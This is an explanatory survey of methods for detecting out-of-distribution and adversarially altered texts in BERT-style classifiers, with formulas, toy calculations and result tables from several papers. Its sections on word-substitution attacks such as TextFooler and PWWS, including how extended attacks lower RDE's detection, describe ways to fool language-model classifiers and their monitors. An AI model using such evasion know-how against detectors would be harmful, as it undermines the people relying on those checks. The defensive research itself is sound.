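A BERT classifier condenses a whole text into one vector, h, of 768 numbers. Its last layer turns h into a logit f_j for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

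p_j = exp(f_j) / Σ_i exp(f_i)

A detector can take its score from the probabilities, the logits or h itself.

### Four standard scores

In this table, a higher score always means a more abnormal text.

| Score | Formula | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max_j p_j | The probabilities |
| Energy | −log Σ_j exp(f_j) | The logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | h, plus a mean vector μ_c for each label and a shared covariance matrix S, estimated from labelled texts |
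| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖h − h_(k)‖, where h_(k) is the k-th closest training vector | h, plus the stored vectors of the training texts |

*Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) defines higher scores as more abnormal, but prints the Mahalanobis score with a minus sign, which gives more abnormal inputs lower scores.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two labels, logits of 10 and 2 give the top label a probability of 99.97%, and so do logits of 4 and −4, but the energies in the two cases are −10 and −4. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from image recognition, where a normal and an abnormal picture had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. On a classifier of small photographs, energy lowered the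 average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, although AUROC rose by only one point.

They also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the input, because training lowers the energy of the training data. But adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, and therefore not the training loss. So training doesn't force energy to track density, even if it often does.

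The Mahalanobis score comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It models the vectors of each label as a Gaussian cloud and measures how far h lies from the nearest centre, relative to the spread of the cloud. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that the Gaussian assumption was chosen because Gaussian clouds would produce label probabilities of the softmax form. However, a softmax classifier can also have clouds of other shapes. The survey cites, as partial support for the assumption, the finding that assigning images to the nearest cloud was about as accurate as softmax. That shows the centres are well placed, but it doesn't test whether the Gaussians fit the edges of the clouds, which a detector depends on.

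Nearest-neighbour distance assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it needs more storage. The vectors of 25,000 training reviews contain 19.2 million numbers, while two means and a covariance matrix contain about 590,000. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the stored vectors with a smaller set of cluster centres and reports storage savings of up to 87%.

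### A Mahalanobis example in two dimensions

Suppose h has only two numbers. The first separates positive from negative reviews, and the second varies from text to text without affecting the label. The positive cloud has its centre at (4, 0) and the negative one at (−4, 0). In both, the first number has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a text at (a, b) to the positive centre is then

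(a − 4)²/1 + b²/4

| Text | h | Distance to positive | Distance to negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positive review | (4.5, 2) | 1.25 | 73.25 | 1.25 |
| The same review with a harmless rare synonym | (4.2, 2.4) | 1.48 | 68.68 | 1.48 |
| The same review after a successful attack | (−0.5, 1) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Text from another source | (4, 8) | 16 | 80 | 16 |

In two dimensions, 5% of the texts in a Gaussian cloud have a squared distance above 5.99. With a cut-off of 5.99, the detector flags both the attack and the text from another source.

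The attacked review and a text at (−4, 3.64) are both 3.64 from the negative centre by ordinary distance. The second text's score is only 3.3, because the score takes covariance into account and texts vary more in that direction from the centre.

A softmax classifier that matches these clouds would give the attacked review a 98% probability of being negative and the text from another source an almost 100% probability of being positive, so softmax would catch neither. Energy would catch the attack, whose top logit is −6 when ordinary texts average 8. Energy would still miss the text from another source, because that text is unusual only in the second number, which doesn't affect the logits. A real two-label classifier reduces 768 numbers to two logits, so h can be unusual in many directions without affecting either score.

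### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues built robust density estimation (RDE) to detect replaced words with a refined version of this idea:

1. Run the classifier on 8,000 of its training texts and keep the vector of each one.
2. Reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 100 with kernel PCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most and drops the rest. The kernel version can also keep curved patterns.
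3. For each label, estimate a mean and a covariance matrix from the most compact subset of its texts. The method, called minimum covariance determinant, looks for the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. By default, the subset contains slightly more than half the texts.
4. For a new text, take the label c that the classifier predicts and the reduced vector z, and compute the log density

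log p(z) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det S_c + constant

5. Flag the text if its density is below a threshold.

The first term is the Mahalanobis distance again, with a separate covariance matrix for each label. Fitting takes about 25 seconds and requires no altered texts.

#### Why fewer dimensions and fewer outliers help

A covariance matrix for 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 8,000 texts, while a matrix for 100 numbers has 5,050.

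Errors distort the Mahalanobis distance most in directions where the vectors barely vary. Yoo and colleagues found directions in BERT and RoBERTa with a variance of about 10⁻¹². The squared distance divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance, so an error of 0.001 in the mean along such a direction adds (0.001)²/10⁻¹², or one million. An ordinary text should have a squared distance of about 768. Dropping these directions removes the problem.

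Outliers in the training data inflate the estimated variance, which can make unusual texts seem closer to the mean. Suppose nine texts have the values −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 on one feature, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.5. A new text at 5 has a squared distance of 16.7. Adding a tenth training text at 10 would move the mean to 1 and raise the variance to 11.3, and the new text's squared distance would fall to 1.4.

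#### Results

The table gives the share of attacks on BERT that each method caught when it flagged 10% of clean texts. "Plain Gaussian" uses all 768 numbers and all the sampled texts.

| Dataset | Attack | FGWS | Plain Gaussian | With kernel PCA | Full RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 84.6% | 86.3% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 88.2% | 75.7% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| IMDb | BAE | 62.1% | 81.8% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
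| IMDb | TF-adj | 72.6% | 88.3% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 82.4% | 77.8% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| AG News | PWWS | 91.0% | 70.4% | 89.8% | 88.7% |
| AG News | BAE | 64.3% | 72.7% | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| AG News | TF-adj | 63.8% | 71.0% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 60.8% | 33.3% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 79.9% | 23.2% | 46.6% | 54.3% |
| SST-2 | BAE | 34.7% | 32.6% | 45.4% | 48.0% |

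Across the full benchmark that Yoo and colleagues released with the method, RDE had a higher AUROC than FGWS, perplexity and the plain Gaussian in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. RDE used no examples of attacks, whereas FGWS used examples of each attack to tune its frequency threshold.

Kernel PCA brings most of the improvement here, while removing outliers adds a little and sometimes lowers the result by a point. Removing outliers can help much more with RoBERTa, where it raised the share of BAE attacks caught on AG News from 77.8% to 89.3%.

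It is less clear how much of the first gain comes from having fewer dimensions. On IMDb with BERT, ordinary PCA raised the share of BAE attacks caught from 81.8% to only 83.5%, while kernel PCA raised it to 92.5%. Most of the benefit for BERT therefore came from kernel PCA's ability to capture curved patterns. With RoBERTa, the share was 75.5% without PCA, 88.2% with ordinary PCA and 95.4% with kernel PCA. The plain Gaussian also did much worse than RDE on Yelp reviews with BERT, with an AUROC of about 67% against every attack, compared with 95% to 96% for RDE.

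On IMDb and AG News, PWWS was the hardest attack for RDE to detect and the easiest for FGWS, so a system might benefit from using both. TF-adj was the easiest for RDE, but it is hard for FGWS because it strictly limits how much a replacement can change the meaning. Neither method does well on SST-2, and Yoo and colleagues suspect the cause is its short sentences, which have a median length of 16 words.

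RDE also works against misspellings. In a separate test with an attack that alters characters, its AUROC was between 91% and 93%.

### Distances to neighbouring texts

Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, compare each text with nearby texts instead of fitting a distribution to the vectors. They assume the vectors of texts with the same predicted label lie on a common surface. An attack moves a text's vector towards another label's surface, where it is probably further from its neighbours than a genuine text's vector would be.

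One of their two detectors adapts *local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) from image recognition. If r_1, …, r_k are the distances from a text to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID = −[(1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k)]⁻¹

If a text's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its LID is 1.7. At distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the LID is 8.5, because no neighbour is much closer than the others. Doubling every distance leaves the LID unchanged, so it measures how the neighbours are spaced, not how far the text is from them. The detector computes the LID at each of BERT's 12 layers and passes the 12 values to a logistic regression, a classifier that weights and adds them.

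The other detector, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE), does measure distance, from the input to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. It does this with vectors from each of four models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART) and passes the four distances to a logistic regression. Unlike RDE, both detectors need altered texts for training.

Liu, Dras and Zhang tested them on IMDb and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other. BERT was the victim. The attacks introduced typing errors, replaced words using a version of the genetic attack, or rephrased text by translating it into another language and back. Half the texts were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. DISP, the trained detector of replaced tokens, and FGWS served as comparisons where they applied:

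| Dataset | Attack | DISP | FGWS | LID | MDRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Characters | 89.4% | – | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| IMDb | Words | 77.1% | 79.6% | 84.1% | 75.6% |
| IMDb | Phrases | – | – | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| MultiNLI | Characters | 75.0% | – | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| MultiNLI | Words | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 63.2% |
| MultiNLI | Phrases | – | – | 61.5% | 68.1% |

Liu, Dras and Zhang claim that their two detectors, LID and MDRE, give the best results on replaced words, but this is true only if we pick the better detector for each dataset. LID did best on IMDb and worst on MultiNLI, while MDRE did worst on IMDb and best on MultiNLI. An accuracy of 63% on MultiNLI is also not much use. They note that their methods work less well when clean test texts differ from the training texts, and they chose a MultiNLI test set drawn from different sources than the training set.

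### Smoothness between layers

BLOOD uses the way a vector changes from one layer to the next. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, suggest that training makes these changes smooth around ordinary texts and has less effect elsewhere. A change is smooth if slightly different vectors at one layer lead to only slightly different vectors at the next. If h_l is the text's vector after layer l, the score is

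φ_l(x) = Σ_i Σ_j (∂(h_(l+1))_i / ∂(h_l)_j)²

If each vector has two numbers, a layer that passes on small changes without altering them scores 1² + 1² = 2. A layer that triples changes in one number and leaves changes in the other unaltered scores 3² + 1² = 10.

With 768 numbers per vector, the sum has 589,824 terms. BLOOD estimates the sum by drawing two random vectors v and w, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computing (wᵀJv)², where J is the matrix of derivatives. The cross terms cancel on average, which leaves the sum of squares. Jelenić and colleagues averaged this value over 50 draws. The method needs the model's weights but no training data, so it suits models that someone else trained on private data.

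The experiments with BLOOD used whole texts from a different source as the abnormal inputs, never texts with replaced words. The normal texts came from eight classification datasets and the abnormal ones from a large general corpus. With an ELECTRA classifier, the BLOOD score from the last pair of layers had an AUROC of 78.1% on SST-2, compared with 73.8% for softmax, and 96.7% on patent summaries, compared with 78.6%. With RoBERTa on AG News, it did worse than softmax (62.0% compared with 73.6%), although averaging over all layers raised it to 77.5%. Mahalanobis distance, which unlike BLOOD needs training data, did better than BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations of classifier and dataset.

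Subtler shifts were harder to detect. When the normal texts were film sentences and the abnormal ones were Yelp reviews, BLOOD reached only 63% with RoBERTa and 59% with ELECTRA. That was better than every other score in the comparison, but far below the 98.7% that perplexity achieved on the same kind of background shift. For a semantic shift, in which half the topics of a newsgroup collection were missing from training, BLOOD had an AUROC of about 62% with both models, while Mahalanobis distance had 72% with RoBERTa and 64% with ELECTRA.

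BLOOD's performance also depends on how difficult the classifier's task is. When Jelenić and colleagues cut the patent task from nine categories to two, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 96.7% to 71.7%, while softmax's rose from 78.6% to 93.2%. Most attacks in this research target two-label sentiment classifiers, so BLOOD may be poorly suited to detecting them. However, Tuck and Verma found that masking a word moves the vector of an altered text about twice as far as that of a clean one. If this instability also appears between layers, BLOOD could detect adversarial substitutions, but this is a guess.

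### How one word can move the vector of a whole text

Averaging token scores hides a single strange word in a long review. But training shapes the vector h for the classifier's task, so a word that matters to the label can move h a long way, however long the text is.

An adversarial attack searches for such words. On IMDb reviews, TextFooler queried BERT an average of 558 times per text, and PWWS 1,681 times. The label depends on the text only through h, so a successful attack must move h across a *decision boundary*, a surface where the classifier switches from one label to another.

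An attack can push h across the boundary without moving it somewhere unusual. In the two-dimensional example, moving the review all the way to (−3, 1) would leave its score unchanged at 1.25. The detector catches the text at (−0.5, 1) because that point lies in the sparsely populated region between the clouds. The attack stopped there because attacks normally stop as soon as the label changes.

Yoo and colleagues tested this by making attacks continue until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label. On IMDb, RDE's AUROC against TextFooler fell from 97.7% to 94.7% with BERT and from 98.6% to 92.9% with RoBERTa. FGWS and perplexity improved because the longer attacks replaced more words. Against the extended PWWS attack on RoBERTa, FGWS reached 95.3% and RDE 92.0%.

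A defender can recover some of the lost detection performance. Yoo and colleagues trained the classifier to be unsure about 80 ordinary attacks, so that their vectors moved towards the boundary. This raised RDE's AUROC against the extended attacks to between 94.2% and 95.6%, with a negligible effect on the classifier's accuracy. Attacks extended even further could evade RDE, but their texts were less grammatical, had higher perplexity and were less faithful to the original meaning.

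Results from Liu, Dras and Zhang suggest that the movement is partly specific to the classifier under attack. When word replacements fooled their BERT classifier on IMDb, RoBERTa still classified 87% of the same texts correctly. Even a second BERT, trained with a different random seed, classified 70% correctly. Nearest-neighbour distance detected the replacements with 75.4% accuracy using BERT's vectors alone, compared with 66.5% using RoBERTa's alone. If the replacements had simply made the reviews strange, we would expect less difference between the models. Typing errors seem to make text strange in general, since they could be detected with 86% accuracy from RoBERTa's vectors alone, even though they rarely fooled RoBERTa.

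### Rare words chosen at random

Nobody chooses a random rare word for its effect on h, so replacing "hilarious" with "uproarious" in a long, enthusiastic review should leave h near the middle of the positive cloud, like the harmless synonym in the example. A density detector should not flag the review. This is an inference, and it could be wrong if the model has learned the rare word poorly. Such a word might move h in a direction that doesn't affect the label but along which ordinary texts hardly vary, which would sharply increase the Mahalanobis distance.

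The closest measurement comes from an experiment in which Yoo and colleagues counted failed attacks, which they normally left out, as altered texts that RDE should detect. AUROC changed little for TextFooler and PWWS, which seldom fail on IMDb, but dropped drastically for BAE and TF-adj.

A rough calculation shows how large the drop could be. If RDE can't distinguish failed attacks from clean text at all, its AUROC on them is 50%. BAE succeeds on 64% of IMDb reviews, and RDE's AUROC on those is 96.9%, so its AUROC on successful and failed attacks combined would be 0.64 × 96.9 + 0.36 × 50, or 80%. For TF-adj, which succeeds on only 11%, the combined AUROC would be 55%.

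The replacements in failed attacks were still chosen to damage the classifier's prediction, so they probably affect h more than a synonym chosen without regard to the classifier. If so, random rare words would be even harder to detect. But Yoo and colleagues warn that some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original text, and no detector could be expected to find those. Their experiment doesn't separate these from texts in which several words changed but the label stayed the same.

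## Scoring every token and pooling the scores

A density detector will probably miss a rare word that hardly changes the vector of a whole text. Other detectors keep a vector or a score for every token and combine them only at the end. They don't need the word to change a victim classifier's prediction, so they could in principle catch "picturedrome" in a long, enthusiastic review. Whether they do depends on how much the word differs from normal words and whether the pooling preserves that difference.

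### Replacing the mean with attention

Models that summarise or translate have no labels, so no classifier vector h to test. A common substitute is to average all the token vectors and measure the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the centre of the training texts. This fails in the toy case from Hofmann and colleagues, where normal and OOD texts both average to about (0, 0). Their detector, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with weighted ones.

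It starts by writing the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions:

d² = Σ_j (w_j · z̄ − w_j · μ)²

Here z̄ is the average token vector, μ is the centre of the training texts, and each vector w_j sets a direction and a scale. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 1 and 4, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, ½). For a text at (a, b) and a centre at (4, 0), the sum is (a − 4)² + b²/4, the same formula as before.

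AP-OOD keeps the sum but computes a separate average for each direction:

z̄_j = Σ_s a_s z_s, with a_s = exp(β w_j · z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w_j · z_t)

These *attention weights* are larger for tokens that lie further along w_j, and β controls how much larger. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, so z̄_j is the ordinary mean. At a very high β nearly all the weight goes to one token, so the result is close to a maximum. AP-OOD computes the centre in the same way, from all the tokens of the training texts together.

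In the toy case, take a single direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1:

- A normal text has tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their products with w are 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of the products is 1.93.
- An OOD text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both products are 0, so the average is 0.

The centre of the training texts is also 1.93. The squared distance to the centre is therefore 0 for the normal text and 3.7 for the OOD text. At β = 0, it would be 0 for both.

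AP-OOD learns its direction vectors w_j from normal texts by minimising the texts' average squared distance d² minus Σ log ‖w_j‖². Without the logarithms, training could make every distance zero by shrinking every w_j to zero.

The weights favour tokens that lie far along w_j, which isn't the same as favouring unusual tokens. Suppose 99 of 100 tokens have a product of 0 and an odd one has a product of 5. At β = 1 the odd token gets 60% of the weight, and the pooled value is 3.0, compared with 0.05 for the mean. If the odd token's product is −5 instead, it gets less than 0.01% of the weight and practically disappears, unless another direction picks it up. The choice of β matters too. At 0.25, the token with a product of 5 would get only 3.4% of the weight. (Real products have their own scale, so these numbers only show the mechanism.)

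### Results on documents from other sources

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on PEGASUS, a summariser that they used in a version trained on XSUM, a set of BBC articles. They compared it with Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors and with Deep SVDD, which learns to map normal texts close to a single point and scores a text by its distance from that point. These are the FPR95 values, the shares of OOD texts that pass as normal:

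| Source of the OOD texts | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 64.0% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.69% | 27.84% | 4.67% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the news articles. Reddit posts and dialogues were already easy to distinguish from BBC articles by their average vectors.

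Translation was much harder. For a model trained on the English–French data of WMT15, a translation competition, AP-OOD lowered the best average FPR95 from 77.08%, achieved by perplexity, to 70.37%, so it still missed about seven in ten OOD texts. The entropy of the model's predictions outperformed AP-OOD on four of the eight OOD sources. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how tightly the input constrains the output. An article has many good summaries, so a model can be uncertain about the wording even when nothing is wrong. Uncertainty is a more useful warning in translation because a sentence has fewer good translations.

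The abstract of Hofmann and colleagues' conference version gives somewhat different figures, with FPR95 falling from 27.77% to 5.91% on XSUM and from 75.19% to 68.13% on WMT15. The 5.91% matches their result for β = 0.5 in a sensitivity test, so the settings probably explain the difference on XSUM.

That test also compared pooling settings. Average FPR95 on XSUM was 58.6% at β = 0, 25.4% at about 0.03, 4.0% at 0.25, 10.9% at 1 and 18.2% at 2. The best setting lay between the mean and the maximum, even though whole documents had changed. The β = 0 result overstates the harm done by averaging, because ordinary Mahalanobis distance also uses averages and had an FPR95 of 39.7%. The β = 0 version apparently used only 256 directions, compared with 1,024 for the full Mahalanobis distance.

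As with tokens, a detector can sum the evidence from all the directions or use only the most abnormal one. Summing gave an FPR95 of 5.9%, while using only the most abnormal direction gave 10.5%. This suggests that a document from another source differs a little along many directions.

Hofmann and colleagues call this setting unsupervised because AP-OOD learned its directions only from normal texts. But they chose β and the number of directions by testing on C4, a general web corpus, as a stand-in for OOD text. When they also trained on 10,000 C4 texts, FPR95 on XSUM fell to 0.11%.

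None of these tests measures how well AP-OOD detects a replaced word. Every OOD text in the summarisation tests is a whole document from another source, so a detector can succeed by adding up small differences from hundreds of tokens. Hofmann and colleagues also examined the attention weights on one generated summary for each of the four sources and found it hard to attribute the abnormality to a single token or a small group of tokens.

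### Data with a label for every word

To find out whether a detector picks the right words, researchers need texts in which someone has marked them. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, released three such datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Abnormal texts | What the marked words are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 4,518 text messages | 393 | Gibberish such as "jasdhnjsdb", inserted into normal messages |
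| Review | 1,100 reviews of one restaurant | 50 | Strongly negative wording |
| Grammar | 300 sentences | 30 | Grammatical errors |

The dataset names can be misleading. In the spam dataset, the abnormal texts are ordinary messages with random characters inserted, which the detector must find. In the review dataset, the abnormal texts are negative reviews with no words replaced. "Tasteless" counts as abnormal because the training data contains only positive reviews. The grammar dataset comes closest to word replacement, but its wrong words are usually common ones.

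Cao and colleagues list extremely rare or archaic vocabulary as a possible word-level anomaly, but none of the three datasets targets it. A detector could therefore do well on all three and still miss a rare word such as "uproarious".

### Comparing words with a store of normal ones

Cao and colleagues' own detector, TokenCore, adapts a method from image recognition. It scores whole words, although it calls them tokens, and works as follows:

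1. Run BERT on the normal training texts.
2. If BERT splits a word into pieces, combine their vectors by taking the highest value in each position. Pieces with vectors (0.2, −1.0) and (−0.5, 0.7) become (0.2, 0.7).
3. Store the resulting vector for every word in the training texts.
4. Score each word of a new text by the distance from its vector to the nearest stored one.
5. Average the word scores to get a score for the text.

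BERT's vectors depend on context, so a common word in an unusual context can have a vector far from everything in the store. A legitimate rare word can too, because the store may contain nothing similar.

Averaging the token scores fits badly with the paper's definition of an abnormal text, which requires only one abnormal word. Taking the maximum score would fit that definition better. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a mean can dilute strong signals, but warn that a maximum can put too much weight on one false alarm.

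Cao and colleagues trained on half the normal texts and tested on the rest plus all the abnormal ones. For individual words, TokenCore's AUROC was 82.7% on reviews, 67.9% on spam and 63.7% on grammar. Two older general-purpose detectors did better on the spam words, at about 82%. Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT's training makes its vectors reflect meaning more than spelling, so corrupted characters and grammatical errors change the vectors less. Text messages also contain many abbreviations and misspellings, so the store may already contain vectors that resemble those of gibberish.

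For whole texts, TokenCore's AUROC was 95.9% on reviews but only 58.6% on spam. Its AUPRC for spam, with abnormal texts as positives, was 20.7%, not far above the roughly 16% expected by chance.

### Separate scores for form and meaning

If a language model's vectors obscure misspellings, a detector can inspect the letters directly. *DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives each word one score for its form and local context and another for its meaning.

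The form score uses 16 numbers. Ten describe the word as a string, including its length, its share of digits and capitals, and how often characters repeat. The other six compare its vector with those of the two words on either side, using measures such as similarity and distance, and can reveal a repeated word such as "the the". DiFA then computes the Mahalanobis distance from these 16 numbers to those of normal words. The string "uproarious" would look ordinary, so any signal would have to come from the six context numbers.

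The meaning score comes from three neural networks that learn from normal text. An encoder transforms the words' BERT vectors, and a decoder called the teacher tries to reconstruct the originals. A poor reconstruction suggests an odd word, but a powerful teacher may reconstruct odd words well too. DiFA therefore adds a smaller decoder, the student, which learns to copy the teacher's output on normal text. On an abnormal word the two are more likely to disagree. If h is the original vector, h_T the teacher's version and h_S the student's, the score is

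D(h_T, h) + D(h_S, h_T)

where D combines squared distance with a penalty for pointing in different directions.

#### Calibrating and combining them

The two scores have different scales, so DiFA converts each into a measure of rarity. If N of the R normal words in a reference set score at least as high as the new word, then

p = (1 + N) / (1 + R)

and the evidence is e = −log p. With 9,999 reference words, a word that 99 of them match or exceed has p = 0.01 and e = 4.6. A word that scores higher than all of them has e = 9.2. That is the ceiling, so a slightly stranger word than any in the reference set gets the same evidence as complete gibberish.

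These values of p are the kind of p-values that higher criticism combines across a text. DiFA instead uses them to combine the two scores for each word:

s = a e_meaning + (1 − a) e_form + b √(e_meaning × e_form)

A small network computes a and b for each word, and the last term gives extra weight to words that look odd in both meaning and form. If a rare synonym has e_meaning = 4 and e_form = 1, and the network outputs a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the word's score is 2.8 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 3.5.

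That network needs abnormal examples, so Qian and colleagues make them from normal texts by scrambling a word's characters, replacing its vector, or both. Scrambled characters closely resemble the gibberish in the spam dataset, so training on them partly prepares DiFA for that test, even though it never trains on real anomalies. Replacing a vector is a rougher imitation of replacing a word, because a real replacement would also change the vectors BERT computes for the neighbouring words.

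### Weak signals inside one vector

An anomaly can be hard to detect in a single word's vector, just as it can in a long text. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SIM* that corrupted words often differ from normal ones in only a few of the 768 numbers in a BERT vector, and that measuring distance over all 768 dilutes the difference.

An idealised calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 768 numbers are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and an anomaly adds 2 to each of 12 of them. For ordinary words, the sum of squares over the full vector has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39. The anomaly adds 48 on average, or 1.2 standard deviations. For the 12 affected numbers alone, the standard deviation is 4.9, so the same increase is 9.8 standard deviations.

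SIM therefore cuts the vector into equal blocks of consecutive numbers, called subspaces, and uses attention to combine information across them before a small network computes the score. The benefit in the calculation depends on all 12 affected numbers falling into one subspace. There's no obvious reason why related numbers should be next to each other in BERT's vectors, so SIM relies heavily on attention to combine information from different subspaces.

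SIM also manufactures its training anomalies, but it does so entirely in vector space:

1. Take the vector of a normal word and find its nearest neighbours in the current batch.
2. Push the vector away from them, by an amount that depends on how far away they are.
3. Move it back to its original distance from the centre of the batch.

A manufactured word's vector is in the wrong place but no further from the centre than a normal vector, so the scorer can't learn to detect it by flagging everything far from the centre. The loss pulls the scores of normal words towards 0 and pushes those of manufactured words above a fixed margin. The text's score is the highest score of any word in it.

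The best push size depends on the anomaly. Spam needed a small push, while reviews and grammar needed larger ones, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which size to use.

### Results on the three datasets

The table combines results from the three papers, with AUROC for each dataset, first for single words and then for whole texts.

| Detector | Level | Spam | Review | Grammar | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC |
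|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore | Words | 67.9% | 82.7% | 63.7% | 71.4% | 3.6% |
| SIM | Words | 98.4% | 74.8% | 72.1% | 81.8% | 17.3% |
| DiFA | Words | 99.2% | 89.1% | 87.4% | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| TokenCore | Texts | 58.6% | 95.9% | 65.5% | 73.4% | 40.6% |
| SIM | Texts | 88.5% | 95.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| DiFA | Texts | 90.7% | 97.8% | 73.1% | 87.2% | 59.7% |

At the word level, the AUPRC values are much lower than the AUROC values because abnormal words are so rare. On spam words, for example, SIM had an AUROC of 98.4% but an AUPRC of only 28.7%.

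Yan and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Its AUPRC on spam words was 38.8%, higher than SIM's, but its AUROC on review and grammar words was below 50%. These results are weak evidence about larger or newer models.

Their ablation tests, which remove one part of SIM at a time, leave it unclear whether dilution inside the vector was the problem. Replacing the attention across subspaces with an ordinary network cut the AUROC on spam words from 98.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. But TokenCore reached 70.3% in the same paper by comparing whole vectors, so the vectors must still contain some of the information. The altered version of SIM more likely failed to learn anything useful from its manufactured anomalies.

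DiFA's parts give a clearer picture, because Qian and colleagues measured each score alone:

| Score used for words | Spam AUROC | Review AUROC | Grammar AUROC | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 98.6% | 90.8% | 57.5% | 18.1% |
| Form only | 95.0% | 78.9% | 94.4% | 25.6% |
| Both, combined by DiFA | 99.2% | 89.1% | 87.4% | 34.7% |

On grammar, the form score alone beats the full detector by seven points of AUROC, and its AUPRC is more than twice as high (25.1% compared with 11.6%). The meaning score is close to useless there, and adding it makes detection worse. This may be because none of the manufactured anomalies is a grammatical error, so the network has no examples that would teach it to ignore the meaning score. On reviews, the meaning score alone also has a slightly higher AUROC than the combination, but a much lower AUPRC.

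The resemblance between the manufactured anomalies and the spam data can't explain most of DiFA's success on spam words, because the two separate scores are fitted only to normal text and already reach 95.0% and 98.6%. The resemblance could explain some of the rise in AUPRC on spam, from 26.0% for the better single score to 45.8% for the combination.

### Mean, maximum, top-k or learned pooling

DiFA computes four candidate scores for a text from the scores of its words, then uses another small network to weight them. The candidates are the maximum, the average of the k highest scores (top-k), an adjustable average that favours high scores, and the log-sum-exp, log Σ exp(s_i), which behaves like a soft maximum. The network takes these four scores and other numbers, such as the mean and the text's length, as input. It learns the weights from texts with artificial anomalies in either one word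 or several.

Two invented eight-word texts with the same mean score illustrate how pooling rules differ. In the first, one word scores 4.0 and the others score between 0.3 and 0.6. In the second, every word scores 0.9.

| Pooling | One strange word | Every word slightly strange |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of the top 3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Log-sum-exp | 4.2 | 3.0 |

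The log-sum-exp also rises with length. Eight words that each score 0.9 give 3.0, and 80 such words would give 5.3, which is higher than the score of the short text with a truly strange word. A network that is given the length can correct for this.

Qian and colleagues applied different pooling rules to the same word scores from DiFA:

| Pooling | Spam AUROC | Review AUROC | Grammar AUROC | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC |
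|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.7% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 83.0% | 37.7% |
| Maximum | 89.5% | 97.1% | 70.6% | 85.7% | 55.4% |
| Top-k | 87.1% | 97.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% | 54.2% |
| Learned | 90.7% | 97.8% | 73.1% | 87.2% | 59.7% |

The mean is clearly worse on spam and reviews, where only a few words are anomalous. On reviews, AUPRC was 43.2% with the mean and 88.0% with the maximum. The earlier calculations on sparse signals predict this effect, which appears here with real text and imperfect word scores.

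There is less evidence that a detector needs to learn its pooling. The learned version's average AUROC is only 0.1 points higher than that of top-k, though its AUPRC is 5.5 points higher. On grammar, both the mean and top-k have a higher AUROC than the learned version. This may be because a grammatical error affects the scores of several words. In "a social issues", either "a" or "issues" could be the mistake, and DiFA's form score also compares each word with its neighbours.

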